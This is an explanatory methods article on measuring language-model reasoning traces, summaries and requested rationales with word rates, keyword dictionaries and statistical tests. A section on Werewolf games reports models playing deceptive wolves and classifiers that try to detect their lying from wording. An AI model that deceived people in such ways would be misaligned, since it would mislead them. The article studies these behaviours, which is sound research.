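# Word counts and topic models of language model reasoning text as evidence of how models behave

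## What text is analysed, and what the counts are meant to show

A language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. An ordinary model starts answering a question at once, while a reasoning model first writes out its working: it restates the problem, tries an approach, checks the result, and sometimes switches to another approach. Researchers call this text a reasoning trace. In *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025) attribute the progress of reasoning models mainly to reinforcement learning, a kind of training that here rewards working that leads to a correct answer. OpenAI's o1 came first, in 2024, but the company did not release its traces. The Chinese company DeepSeek released the traces of its model R1, so outside researchers could study them.

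A trace reads like a person thinking aloud, so it looks like a record of why the model answered as it did. But the volume of text makes traces hard to read in full. Felder, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *RETRACE*, cite an average of over 15,000 tokens per mathematics question for one small reasoning model, so a test of a thousand questions would produce some 15 million. In *Do Language Models Mix?*, a study of how well six models randomise their choices, Foster (2026) ran keyword searches over about 27,000 replies and read 68 in full.

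The simplest method is to measure how often a word occurs per 1,000 words or tokens and compare that rate between models. A keyword dictionary extends the count to a list of words or patterns that stand for one concept, such as planning ahead. A topic model needs no list. It groups the words or texts of a whole collection (a corpus) into recurring themes, based on which words tend to occur together. Researchers usually offer the counts as evidence that one model plans further ahead than another, doubts itself more, or pays more attention to an opponent's interests.

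### Traces, summaries and requested rationales

The text under the count can be any of three things.

The text analysed may be the full trace. In *Thinking Mode*, DeepSeek's guide for developers, a user asks about tomorrow's weather in Hangzhou. The second of the trace's two sentences is "I need to get tomorrow's date first, then call the weather function." The model then looks up the date. Full traces come mostly from open-weight models, whose makers publish the numerical parameters so that anyone can run the model on their own machines and keep everything it writes.

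The text may instead be a provider's summary, a shortened account shown in place of the trace. OpenAI's developer guide *Reasoning models* gives a sample summary for the question "What is the capital of France?" The summary is a first-person paragraph of about 75 words, headed "Answering a simple question", while the answer is six words long. The summary includes the remark that, because Paris is known for its art and culture, "it might be nice to add just a hint of that charm."

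The text may also be a requested rationale, an explanation that the prompt asks the model to write in a form the researcher sets. A prompt might tell the model to fill in the headings "Situation", "What the other side will do" and "Decision". Researchers have analysed text of this kind from simulations of a nuclear crisis, for example. The required form can also be very simple. Foster told the models to think step by step and to end with the sentence "Therefore, I choose X." A reasoning model given such a prompt may well have written a hidden trace before it starts the rationale, in which case the rationale is its second account of its reasoning.

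### Which models show their traces

For most of the leading commercial models, outsiders cannot get the trace. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, the current guide to reasoning in the Claude models, no setting gives developers the raw chain of thought (the companies' usual name for the trace). On the newer Claude models, developers get even a summary only if they request one. Google charges developers for every token of the full trace but outputs only a summary. xAI provides summaries for Grok 4.7 and returns the reasoning itself only in encrypted form (*Reasoning*, updated November 2026). OpenAI's guide uses an older model, GPT-5.5, as its example, but Foster also received only summaries from GPT-6 Luna.

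Most companies that sell access to their own models withhold the raw reasoning trace. DeepSeek is the main exception. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how those who host its open-weight model gpt-oss can pass on the raw trace, but says that OpenAI's own hosted models will not offer this for the time being.

| Provider | Models | What a researcher can read |
|---|---|---|
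| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5, Fable 5.2 | A summary on request, otherwise nothing |
| OpenAI, hosted models | GPT-5.5 | A summary on request |
| Google | Gemini 3 and 2.5 series, including 3.8 Flash | A summary on request |
| xAI | Grok 4.7 | A summary |
| DeepSeek | V4 Flash, V4 Pro | The full trace |
| OpenAI, open weights | gpt-oss | The full trace |

OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* cites safety as the reason for withholding full reasoning text, and Anthropic cites preventing misuse. The policy has changed over time, which makes it harder to compare old results with new ones. According to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full thinking, while the Claude 4 models return a summary. Marjanović and colleagues noted in 2025 that Google's Gemini 2.5 made its reasoning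 accessible, but Google's current guide, which covers the same series, offers only summaries. A researcher who plots a word's rate across several generations of one model family may therefore be comparing full traces from older models with summaries from newer ones.

Researchers also can't tell from a field's name whether it contains full reasoning traces or summaries. DeepSeek returns full traces in a field named "reasoning_content". Oracle's *New Summarized Thinking Traces for xAI Grok Code Fast 1* describes a field with the same name that contains summaries. A script that collects this field from both services will mix full traces with summaries without raising an error.

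### Four premises between a count and a conclusion

Suppose a researcher finds that model A uses planning words twice as often as model B, and concludes that A plans more before it acts. That conclusion depends on four premises.

1. The text is the model's own reasoning, and not a summary or a form that the prompt imposed.
2. The counted word or topic stands for the mental or analytical act that the researcher attributes to the model. The word "plan" in "pension plan" is not an act of planning.
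3. The written act bears on the answer or action. A model could write out a plan and then do what it would have done without one, which is why researchers run faithfulness experiments, tests of whether the reasoning text reports what actually produced the answer.
4. The difference is due to the model, and not to the task, the prompt, the length of the text or the luck of sampling (a model draws each token at random from a set of likely ones, so the same prompt gives different texts). Marjanović and colleagues found that R1 reasoned for significantly longer about moral and cultural questions in English than in Chinese. Two corpora from a single model can therefore differ for no deeper reason than the language of the question.

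If any of these premises fails, the conclusion is unsupported, and evidence for one premise does little to support the others. For example, a genuine trace can contain many words used in senses the dictionary's compiler didn't intend. Premise 1 comes first because it concerns what the text is, and a researcher can often check it in the documentation before counting anything.

### When a second model wrote the text

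Anthropic states that a different model from the one the developer called writes the summary, and that the thinking model never receives it. The summariser therefore chooses the words. The summary is supposed to keep what Anthropic calls the "key ideas" of the thinking. If it does, counts of broad topics have a fair chance of reflecting the original text. Counts of small words such as "wait", "hmm" and "actually" have much less chance, because those words are likely to be cut first when a text is condensed.

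Anthropic's guide contains two sample summaries for the same question, the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462. One begins "Use Euclidean algorithm." and continues as bare arithmetic. The other begins "I need to find the GCD of 1071 and 462" and then does the same arithmetic. A count of first-person statements of intent would be zero for the first and one for the second. These samples are illustrations, so they don't show how much real summaries vary, but they do show that the count can change when the reasoning barely does.

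OpenAI's paragraph about Paris raises the same doubt because it contains the phrase "I'll aim to", which a dictionary of planning words might well include. One match in about 75 words is a rate of 13 per 1,000, which is high for a question that requires no planning. Nobody outside OpenAI can check whether the hidden trace contained anything similar.

A little algebra shows what this does to comparisons. Let r be a word's rate in the trace and s its rate in the summary, and call k = s/r the retention factor. For two models A and B,

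s_A / s_B = (r_A / r_B) × (k_A / k_B).

The researcher observes the left-hand side and wants the first factor on the right. If A's summaries use a word at twice the rate of B's, the traces may differ twofold while the summarisers behave alike. It is equally possible that the traces do not differ at all and A's summariser keeps the word twice as often. When A and B come from different companies, nothing in the summaries separates these cases. (A summariser can also put in words that the trace never had, and then no factor of this kind helps.)

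Comparisons within one company's models look safer, since k might cancel. Sometimes it probably does, for instance when a researcher compares one model's summaries on two similar tasks in the same week. But the documentation gives several reasons to check first:

- On Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and earlier models, the first few lines of the output are more verbose than the rest. Claude Mythos Preview, by contrast, summarises from the first token. A finding that Claude "reasons more carefully at the start" could come from this alone.
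- OpenAI has more than one summariser, "concise" and "detailed", and which of them a developer can use depends on the model.
- Summaries can be missing. In *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a reply that appears to come from the company confirms that o3 and o3-pro sometimes return none, particularly when the request gives the model tools. The gaps then fall more heavily on one kind of task.
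- The same reply mentions an improved summary pipeline for GPT-5, with plans to extend it to the older models. After such an update, word rates for o3 could move although o3 itself had not changed.

The rate of a word in a summary should also be calculated from the summary's own length. Several providers report how many tokens the hidden trace contained, and Anthropic warns that the billed number will not match the visible text. If a trace has 1,024 tokens, the figure in OpenAI's sample usage record, and its summary has 100 words, two of them "risk", then dividing by the summary's length gives 20 per 1,000 words. Dividing by the hidden token count gives about 2 per 1,000, which describes neither text because the numerator comes from the summary and the denominator from the trace. The token count is still useful as a direct measure of the reasoning's length, although outsiders cannot see which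 words the reasoning contains.

Counts from summaries still have some value, but they describe the summaries rather than the full traces. Foster, who separates the two, writes that the keyword codes for the commercial models "measure what the summary reports", which is about as much as anyone can claim for them.

### When the prompt or the training set the form

When a researcher requests a rationale, the model writes it, but the prompt determines some of the content in advance. Foster's prompt asks for a closing sentence containing "therefore", so anyone who counted that word as a sign of deductive inference would find at least one in every reply that followed the instruction. Foster doesn't do such a count, and includes the sentence to make the choice easy to extract. Required headings shape even more of the text. If the prompt demands a section on what the other side will do, every model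 will write about the other side, and a topic model run on the replies will very likely produce a topic about forecasting because the researcher asked for that section.

When a prompt dictates the sections of a model's response, the presence of an act such as forecasting is evidence that the model followed instructions. Differences in what models write under the same headings are more informative. If one model fills the forecasting section with conditional statements and another makes an unconditional prediction, the headings cannot explain the difference. Such a study can be used to compare models, but it cannot show that any of them would have made a forecast without being asked.

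Requested rationales are also an imperfect substitute for traces that a company withholds. Anthropic warns that several of its recent models, including Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2, might refuse to set out their internal reasoning in the answer. Refusals leave rationales missing from the corpus, and there is no reason to expect them to be missing at random.

A full trace is free of both problems, but training helped shape its form. Marjanović and colleagues reproduce the prompt that DeepSeek used in training R1-Zero, the forerunner of R1. The prompt describes an assistant that first thinks about the reasoning process "in the mind", and it prescribes tags to enclose that reasoning. The training rewarded correct format as well as correct answers. DeepSeek then trained R1 partly on worked examples, including filtered and corrected output from R1-Zero. Some of R1's phrasing may therefore come from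 choices that people made about those examples.

Premise 1 still seems to hold for R1, in a limited sense. The model wrote these tokens itself while working towards its answer, and no one reworded them afterwards. "Its own reasoning" cannot mean reasoning that nobody taught it, since no language model has reasoning of that kind.

### How a model writes and how it decides

Word counts can support the modest claim that one model uses certain words more often than another when writing about the same tasks. They can also support a stronger claim about how the models make decisions, such as that one relies more than the other on planning ahead or weighing risks.

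The modest claim needs premises 1 and 4, that the model wrote the text and that nothing except the model explains the difference. If the researcher replaces "uses planning words" with "writes about its plans", the claim also needs premise 2. Only the strong claim needs premise 3, that the written act bears on what the model does. Word counts support this premise least because they leave out the model's answer.

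Where premise 1 fails, the modest claim still holds in an altered form. A researcher can learn from summaries how a company's product, the model and the summariser together, describes its reasoning to customers, and from requested rationales how a model explains itself when asked in a particular way. Both can be worth knowing, and the modest claim is enough for a company that wants to know what its customers read.

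Careful authors tend to separate claims about the text from claims about the model. Marjanović and colleagues call R1's traces "thoughts" throughout, but add in a footnote that they do not assume these are akin to human thoughts. Felder and colleagues, who built a tool for visualising traces, do not claim that a trace accurately models the underlying processes. Still, changing a verb can turn a claim about the text into one about the model. "The model mentions retaliation more often" describes the text, whereas "The model worries more about retaliation" sounds like a paraphrase but depends on premises 2 and 3, and counting more text does not establish either.

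## Word rates and how to compare them between models

Suppose "assume" occurs 300 times in one model's reasoning traces and 200 times in another's. Whether this shows that the models differ depends on how much text each model wrote, how the occurrences are spread across the problems, and how many other words the researcher looked at before picking this one. These factors bear on premise 4, that the difference is due to the model.

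### Counts, rates and shares

The raw count of a word is the number of times it occurs in a group of texts. It rises with the amount of text, so it tends to be higher for whichever group has more text. *Fightin' Words* (Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn, 2008) shows this with speeches about abortion in the US Senate in 1999 and 2000. By raw count, the most "Republican" words were "the", "of", "and", "is", "to" and "a", because Republicans had spoken more.

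The rate corrects for the amount of text:

rate per 1,000 tokens = 1,000 × count / total tokens.

When comparing word rates between models, dividing by total words is often safer than dividing by total tokens. Model families split text into tokens differently, so the same sentence may be 20 tokens for one model and 24 for another.

The share is the proportion of texts that contain the word at least once. It is easy to explain ("model A mentions risk in 92% of its traces, model B in 39%"), but it misleads when the texts differ in length. If a word occurs at a constant rate of r per 1,000 tokens, a text of L thousand tokens contains rL occurrences on average. If the occurrences are also independent of each other, their number follows the Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of chance events, and the probability of finding none is exp(−rL). The text therefore contains the word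 with probability

1 − exp(−rL).

At r = 0.5, the probability that the word appears at least once is 39% in a text of 1,000 tokens, 92% in one of 5,000, and 99.9% in one of 15,000. So the two models in the example about risk could use the word at the same rate, with A writing five times as much per problem.

The share works well when the texts have equal length, for instance if the researcher cuts every trace after its first 1,000 tokens. It also helps readers interpret the rate, since a high rate with a low share means a few texts contain most of the occurrences.

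### Words that cluster

The formula holds only if one occurrence of a word does not change the chance of the next and the word's rate is the same in every text. Many words fail both conditions. Church (2000), in *Empirical Estimates of Adaptation*, studied how likely a word is to return once it has occurred, and his subtitle gives the result, "The chance of Two Noriegas is closer to p/2 than p2". For a topical word with a 1 in 100 chance of occurring in a text, the chance of seeing it twice would be about 1 in 10,000 if occurrences were independent. According to Church's estimate, which *Know thy corpus! Robust methods for digital curation of Web corpora* (2020) summarises, it is about 1 in 200.

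Linguists call this burstiness. *Variation of word frequencies in Russian literary texts* (2015) attributes it to a word's underlying rate varying from one text to the next, so seeing the word once is evidence that the text has a high rate of it. Burstiness is generally stronger for rarer words and weaker for grammatical ones. In the Spanish text that *Statistical Patterns in Written Language* (2014) examines, "y" (and) and "la" (the) stay close to the Poisson pattern. *Beyond word frequency* (2009) measured the gaps between occurrences of 2,128 common words in about 200 million words of text from an online discussion group. If occurrences were independent, the gaps would follow an exponential curve. That curve fits "also" almost perfectly (R² = 0.99, where 1 is a perfect fit) but fits "theory" poorly (0.49).

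In an invented example, half of a model's traces use a word at a rate of 1 per 1,000 tokens and the other half never use it, so the average rate is again 0.5 per 1,000. The share of traces containing the word is then 32% for traces of 1,000 tokens and 50% for traces of 5,000, where the formula predicts 39% and 92%. A researcher who used the formula to estimate the rate from the 50% share would get 0.14 per 1,000, less than a third of the true average. Researchers therefore cannot use the formula alone to correct shares for differences in text length, at least for words that depend on the topic.

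### How uncertain a rate is

The same model would produce a different count if it solved the problems again, or solved other problems of the same kind. A Poisson interval is the quickest way to express this uncertainty. If occurrences are independent, the standard deviation of a count is roughly its square root, so a 95% interval is the count plus or minus about 1.96 times its square root. For example, if a word occurs 250 times in total across 100 traces of 5,000 tokens each, the square root is 15.8 and the interval is 219 to 281 occurrences, or 0.44 to 0.56 per 1,000 tokens.

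Clustering makes this interval too narrow. If all 250 occurrences come from 25 of the 100 traces, ten in each, they provide much less information than 250 independent events would. The bootstrap accounts for this by resampling whole problems. The researcher draws 100 problems at random with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. The word's rate in this new sample is one plausible alternative result. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the rates form the interval. Here it would run from about 0.33 to 0.67, 2.7 times as wide as the Poisson interval.

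Benoit makes the same point in slides on the analysis of political speeches. Standard errors that depend on the bag-of-words assumption, which ignores word order, are likely too small, so he suggests resampling whole sentences instead. For reasoning traces, the natural unit to resample is larger. If a model answered each problem ten times, the ten traces for a problem share its vocabulary and should be resampled together. If two models answered the same problems, both models' traces for a problem should be included whenever that problem is drawn, so that hard or unusual problems affect both models equally.

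Even a good bootstrap covers only the kind of variation that the researcher resampled. An interval from resampled problems describes how a word rate might vary across other problems of the same sort, but not how it would change with a differently worded prompt.

### Finding the words that distinguish two models

Often a researcher has no particular word in mind and needs to find which of the thousands of words that both models use distinguish model A from model B. Monroe and colleagues found that sorting words by the difference in their rates mostly returns common ones, because the rates of common words differ more by chance than those of rare words. The top of their Democratic list included "to", "my", "and" and "for". Deleting such words with a stop list (a list of words to ignore) is a crude fix, because in a debate about abortion it would delete "her", which almost certainly has political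 content there. For reasoning text it could delete "if" and "because".

Sorting by ratios has the opposite problem of ranking rare words too high. In these speeches, the odds that a Republican senator used a form of "baby", an informative word, were 5.4 times a Democrat's, but the uninformative "April" ranks higher, at 7.4 times. Words that only one party used rank highest of all because their ratio is infinite.

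TF-IDF (term frequency times inverse document frequency) comes from search engines. It multiplies a word's share of one text, f, by a factor that is larger the fewer texts contain the word:

TF-IDF = f × ln(1/d),

where d is the fraction of texts with at least one occurrence. The measure is good at finding what a document is about. It breaks down if the researcher pools all of A's text into one document and all of B's into another. Every word that both models use then has d = 1, and since ln(1) = 0 its score is zero, however different the rates. Only words that one model never used are left. A researcher can avoid this by treating each trace as a document, but then d is the share of texts from above, with all its dependence on length. And TF-IDF has no measure of uncertainty in either version.

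Monroe and colleagues recommend a log-odds ratio with a Dirichlet prior. The prior amounts to some imagined extra text, the same for both sides, which pulls extreme ratios towards no difference. Let a and b be the word's counts in the two groups and N_A and N_B the total tokens. Let α₀ be the size of the imagined text and α the number of times the word occurs in it. Then

δ = ln[(a + α) / (N_A + α₀ − a − α)] − ln[(b + α) / (N_B + α₀ − b − α)],

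and dividing by the approximate standard deviation gives a z-score:

z = δ / √(1/(a + α) + 1/(b + α)).

The simplest prior gives every word the same small α. The informative prior makes each word's α proportional to its frequency in a larger background corpus, so "the" gets a large α and a rare word gets a tiny one. Using the informative prior replaced "the", "you", "not", "of" and "be" in the Republican top 20 with the stems of "alive", "infant", "brutal", "brain" and "necessary".

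The following counts are invented. Each model wrote 100,000 tokens, the imagined text has 1,000, and both models' text together serves as the background.

| Word | Count, model A | Count, model B | Difference per 1,000 tokens | Ratio | z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 5,200 | 5,000 | 2.0 | 1.04 | 2.1 |
| assume | 300 | 200 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 4.4 |
| torus | 6 | 1 | 0.05 | 6 | 1.7 |

The geometry word "torus" makes up 7 of the 200,000 tokens, so α = 1,000 × 7/200,000 = 0.035. The two denominators are practically equal and cancel, which leaves δ = ln(6.035/1.035) = 1.76. The standard deviation is √(1/6.035 + 1/1.035) = 1.06, nearly all of it from the single occurrence in B. The z-score is therefore 1.7, below the usual threshold of 1.96, even though A used the word six times as often. For "assume", δ is only 0.40, but the standard deviation is 0.09 and z is 4.4.

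Sorting the table by difference in rates puts "the" first, by ratio "torus", and by z-score "assume", which a reader would probably find the most interesting. The z-scores also depend on the choice of prior. If the imagined text had 100,000 tokens instead of 1,000, z would drop to 3.2 for "assume" and 1.3 for "torus".

This z-score still treats every token as an independent draw. If "assume" clustered as strongly as the word in the bootstrap example, its standard deviation would be 2.7 times as large and z would be about 1.6. The formula is therefore best for ranking candidate words, which the researcher then checks by resampling problems.

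### Vocabulary copied from the prompt

A model's text repeats words from its instructions and materials. In *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026) searched for each model's characteristic terms, and some of the terms they found were repeated in this way. They gave six chat models the briefings and option menus from four crisis simulations that had been run with students: a Middle East scenario, one on the US, China and Taiwan, one on the Arctic, and one on a wildfire in the United States. Each model faced 63 decisions in the first round and 45 in the second, and gave a requested rationale for every choice. For each model, they listed the 50 terms with the highest TF-IDF weights and kept those on no other model's list.

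ChatGPT's terms included "maritime", "deterrence" and "cyber", Claude's included "commitment", "NATO" and "framework", and Mistral's included "tensions", "escalate" and "pressure". Qwen's included "Greenland", "semiconductor" and "wildfires", which reflect the scenarios more than Qwen's behavior. All six models read the same materials, so the materials alone cannot explain why only Qwen's list has these words. But the difference may only be that Qwen names the subject of a decision more often, while other models write "the region" or "the industry".

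The top-50 rule also adds noise, because a term that ranks 50th for one model and 51st for the other five counts as unique to the first. The corpora are small too. Gemini's and Mistral's explanations averaged about 20 to 25 tokens, so 108 of them contain roughly 2,500 tokens, and a few occurrences can change a term's rank. Solopova and colleagues also prompted each model for all of a scenario's decisions, around 30 with their explanations, in a single reply. If each model ran once per scenario, there were only four independent replies per model to resample. Solopova and colleagues do not report a significance test for the terms and describe them as stylistic differences, which is the most the evidence supports.

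A model may use a word often because the word appears in its prompt or the attached materials. A simple remedy is to analyse such words separately. Rewording the prompt is a stronger test, because a word that the model adopted from the instructions should disappear when they use a synonym. A researcher can also require that a word be unusually frequent in several unrelated settings before treating it as characteristic of the model.

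*Steering Black-Box Large Language Model Agents with Pitfall Anticipation World Model* (Wang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) used this last method. The agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5, worked in two environments: ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science experiments, and WebArena-Lite, a set of tasks on websites. Before each action, a second model forecast where the action would lead, and the agent could then change it. The agent changed 16% to 25% of these actions, depending on the type of forecast and the environment. The researchers compared the forecasts that preceded a change with those that did not, using the log-odds z-score with the simple prior. They calculated the score separately for each environment and ranked words by the lower of the two values, so that a word from chemistry lessons or web pages could not rank at the top because of a high score in only one environment.

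"Without" came first, with a lower value of 34.6, followed by "remains" (21.1), "description" (15.8), "however" (15.7) and "fails" (14.7). "Fails" scored 48.9 in ScienceWorld, so the rule lowered its score considerably. Most of the top words suggest failure or lack of progress. The researchers confirmed this impression by using a language model (an LLM judge) to label the forecasts. It found a warning of failure in 76.8% of 400 forecasts that preceded a change and in 29.0% of 400 that did not.

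These words come from the second model's forecasts, so they do not show how the agent reasons. The agent also had instructions to pick a better action if the forecast showed that the current one would "fail, stall, or lead somewhere unproductive". An agent that follows these instructions will change course after forecasts containing such words. Taking the lower of two z-scores cannot remove this effect, because it is present in both environments.

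Besides counting words, Wang and colleagues ran a test in which the agent received only the forecasts that a classifier judged to contain a warning. The agent solved 65.2% of the ScienceWorld tasks this way, compared with 66.7% when it received every forecast and 54.6% when it received none. On WebArena-Lite the three figures were 72.9%, 74.1% and 72.7%, too close together to show much. The ScienceWorld result supports the idea that most of the benefit comes from the warnings, and it doesn't depend on a word list.

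### Different mixes of tasks

Two models can use a word at the same rate on every kind of task and still have different overall rates, if their mix of tasks differs. Suppose models A and B both use "risk" 4 times per 1,000 tokens on finance problems and once per 1,000 on mathematics. If finance makes up 80% of A's text and 20% of B's, and mathematics makes up the rest, their overall rates are 3.4 and 1.6 per 1,000 tokens.

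Giving both models the same problems does not fully solve this. If A writes long traces about finance and short ones about mathematics while B does the reverse, finance takes up a larger share of A's text than of B's. The remedy is to calculate each model's rate on each problem, take the difference between the models, and average the differences across problems. Monroe and colleagues likewise compare the parties within one topic at a time, and they regard sorting the speeches by topic as a crucial step before any comparison.

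The mix of roles in games causes the same problem. *Tells of a Lying Machine* (Cui, Yang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 5,404 public statements from 150 games of Werewolf that 12 models played in Chinese. A few players in each game are secretly wolves, who try to eliminate the others without being found out. The statements are what the models said to other players, not reasoning text, but the statistical problems are the same.

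Some players on the good side have special roles, such as the seer, who learns each night whether one player is a wolf and reports the results. Comparing all wolves with all good players therefore partly measures who has inspections to report. Cui and colleagues restricted their main comparison to ordinary wolves (1,394 statements) and ordinary villagers (1,791). Wolves used more negation words in the full comparison, and the difference was statistically significant. In the restricted comparison, the difference was less than half as large and no longer significant.

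They also trained classifiers to tell roles apart by their wording. A classifier separated the wolf side from the good side with 85.7% accuracy, but that is not enough to show that it detects lying. The same kind of classifier separated the good side's special roles from ordinary villagers with 89.8% accuracy, although none of those players is a wolf.

Researchers who can generate new text can make a cleaner comparison by keeping the situation the same. Cui and colleagues took 200 moments in the games when a villager had spoken and had six models write a statement for each, once as a villager and once as a wolf instructed to speak like a villager. The preceding conversation was identical in both versions. The wolf statements contained 0.164 more words of certainty per 100 tokens. The role and the instructions about how to speak changed together, so the difference could come from either.

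### Length

A rate corrects for length only if the word is equally likely to appear anywhere in the text, and many words aren't. If two models each write "therefore" once per problem, in the last sentence, the rate is 1 per 1,000 tokens for the model whose traces are 1,000 tokens long and 0.2 for the model whose traces are 5,000 tokens long. A reader comparing these rates could wrongly conclude that the model with longer traces draws fewer conclusions per problem.

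One remedy is to compare stretches of equal length, such as the first 1,000 tokens of every trace. Solopova and colleagues did something similar when they measured lexical diversity, the number of different words divided by the total. This ratio falls as a text gets longer, so they calculated it in windows of 50 tokens and used the full text for shorter explanations. Claude's explanations averaged about 100 tokens, enough to fill the windows, but those from ChatGPT, Gemini and Mistral averaged under 50, so the correction does little for those three models.

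Regression is an alternative when cutting the texts would lose too much. Cui and colleagues fitted this equation to the word scores of the Werewolf statements:

score = baseline of the model + β × (1 for a wolf, 0 for a villager) + λ × length + error.

A score is the number of dictionary matches per 100 tokens, with some long keywords counted twice. The baseline accounts for each model's general habits and λ for the effect of length, so β is the difference between wolves and villagers for the same model at the same length. Brackets show 95% intervals, which allow for statements from the same game being related.

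| Category | Raw difference | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty | +0.068 [0.012, 0.124] | +0.074 [0.020, 0.128] |
| Uncertainty | +0.046 [0.002, 0.093] | +0.072 [0.031, 0.113] |
| Logical reasoning | +0.015 [−0.054, 0.083] | +0.056 [0.004, 0.107] |
| Game terminology | +0.119 [0.013, 0.226] | +0.057 [−0.037, 0.151] |

The adjustment hardly matters for certainty, but it removes an apparently clear difference in game terminology and produces one in logical reasoning that was absent from the raw figures. Printing both the raw and adjusted columns is good practice, because readers would draw different conclusions depending on which one they saw.

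The adjustment for length is limited here because the game platform cut every statement at 240 characters. Of the 5,404 statements, 1,199 had at least 235 characters, and the regression cannot distinguish those that ended there naturally from those that would have been longer. Reasoning traces pose a more basic problem. A model may write longer traces because it checks its work more, and adjusting for length would then remove part of the difference the researcher wanted to measure. In that case, the rate per 1,000 tokens and the count per problem measure different things, and both belong in the results.

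### Many words tested at once

If two models do not differ at all, about 5% of words will still seem to distinguish them at a z-score threshold of 1.96. In a vocabulary of 10,000 words, that is about 500 words, from which a researcher could pick examples to support almost any account of how the models think.

Cui and colleagues used the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected proportion of false findings among those reported. The researcher sorts the p-values (the probability of a difference at least this large if there were no real difference) from smallest to largest and compares the one at rank k with 0.05 × k/m, where m is the number of tests. Every result up to the largest k that passes counts as a finding. With 12 categories, a lone finding needs a p-value below about 0.004. With 10,000 words, it needs one below 0.000005, or a z-score of about 4.6, so the word "assume"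 in the invented example, with a z-score of 4.4, would fail unless other words had similarly low p-values.

Grouping words into categories reduces the number of tests, but a single word can then account for most of a category's result. In the Werewolf games, wolves scored 0.139 higher than villagers on emotional intensification, a category of 13 keywords. Cui and colleagues removed the keywords one at a time. Without "tai", which means "too", the difference fell to 0.002, while removing any other keyword left it between 0.134 and 0.146. "Tai" often has little to do with emotion, as when a wolf calls two matching reports "too much of a coincidence". Human ratings of how emotional the statements were correlated only weakly with the dictionary's score (0.157, where 1 is perfect agreement). Removing each word in turn takes minutes and should be routine for any keyword dictionary.

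No correction for multiple testing accounts for tests that the researcher ran but did not report. Cui and colleagues fixed their word list before they analysed the competition, but acknowledge that they chose the analyses after seeing earlier results. As a safeguard, a researcher can split the problems in half, look for distinctive words in one half, and test only those words in the other.

It also helps to test the whole method on texts where it should find no difference. Monroe and colleagues tried a stricter variant of their method on senators' speeches congratulating sports teams, which should have little to do with party. It found only a few words, all with very small differences. "Football" was very slightly Republican, and "great" and "women" were slightly Democratic. For reasoning traces, a researcher can randomly split the problems given to one model into two groups and compare the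 traces as if they came from two models. If this produces forty distinctive words, a list of fifty from two different models is weak evidence that they differ.

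## Keyword dictionaries, and the difference between mentioning and doing

In a search for distinctive words, the researcher starts from the corpus and interprets whatever turns up. A researcher using a keyword dictionary starts from a concept and counts only the words chosen to stand for it. Dictionary counts therefore depend heavily on premise 2, that these words stand for the act in question.

### How a concept becomes a score

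In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) built a dictionary to find out whether models playing repeated games reason about the future or react to the past. Their forward-looking list has 15 entries. Some are about time ("future", "long-term"), some about influencing the other player ("signal", "reputation", "forgive"), and some about shared gains ("win-win", "both receive"). The history-following list has 16 entries, including "risk", "betray", "retaliate", "pattern" and "consistently".

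Some dictionary entries are stems, such as "recipro", which matches "reciprocate", "reciprocal" and "reciprocity". Entries written out in full can miss other forms of the same word. A search for the string "retaliate" finds "retaliated" but not "retaliation", and a search for "encourage" does not find "encouraging".

Patterns give finer control. In the study of how well models randomise, Foster searched for "die" and "dice" only as whole words, so that "soldier" would not count, but accepted any word that begins with "flip". No such pattern can distinguish the die that a player rolls from the verb "to die", which hardly matters in a game about dollar prizes but would matter in a simulated war.

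The researcher must also decide how to count matches. Foster assigns a code to a reply if the pattern matches anywhere in it, so one mention counts as much as thirty, and the result is the share of replies with that code. Liu and colleagues count every occurrence, so a text that uses the word "risk" once for each of four options contributes four matches. Both rules are defensible, but they can rank the same two models differently.

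Finally, the lists have to become one number. Liu and colleagues use

forward-looking ratio = F / (F + H),

where F and H are the numbers of forward-looking and history-following matches. The length of the text cancels out, which is convenient. The ratio also discards information, because 2 matches out of 4 and 200 out of 400 both give 0.5. And it can rise because F went up or because H went down, which are different findings.

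### Forward-looking words and cooperation

Liu and colleagues had seven open-weight models play four games, including the prisoner's dilemma, against copies of themselves. In each game, a player can gain by defecting, but everyone does better if all cooperate than if all defect. A game lasted up to 500 rounds, and the models could see between 0 and 80 previous rounds. Liu and colleagues prompted the models to write brief reasoning of up to 500 words and then choose an action. The resulting texts are rationales written on request, although they call them reasoning traces.

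In 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, cooperation declined as the visible history grew. GPT-OSS-20B, for example, cooperated in 92.1% of its prisoner's dilemma choices with two rounds visible and in 20.6% with 80. Liu and colleagues call these combinations "memory cursed" and the other ten, where cooperation stayed at 95% or higher, "memory immune". They then applied the dictionary to over 378,000 texts. With 80 rounds visible, the average forward-looking ratio was 0.504 in the immune combinations and 0.340 in the cursed ones. They conclude that the immune models keep reasoning about the future, while the reasoning of the others becomes fixed on the past.

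This result is weaker than the volume of text makes it look. The analysis splits the 28 combinations into two groups by cooperation and compares their averages, so the effective sample size is 28 (from only seven models), not 378,000.

The forward-looking list also includes "maintain cooperat", "continue cooperat" and "mutual cooperat". A model that has cooperated for 80 rounds and is about to do so again will naturally write such phrases, whether or not it has thought about the future. To that extent, the ratio measures cooperation itself, so we would expect the two to correlate.

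Other entries have the opposite effect. Liu and colleagues print a text by Llama-4-Scout from an immune combination as an example of strategic reasoning. According to the text, both players have always made the highest claim and undercutting could provoke the opponent, so the model will keep cooperating. The printed passage contains "consistently" twice and "risk", "retaliate" and "future" once each. Its phrase "continuing to cooperate" matches no entry. The ratio is therefore 1/5, or 0.2, well below the average for the cursed combinations. One text is weak evidence about an average, but describing stable cooperation in these words lowers the ratio for any model. This error biases the results against the paper's finding, while the cooperation phrases bias them towards it, and the averages do not show which effect is larger.

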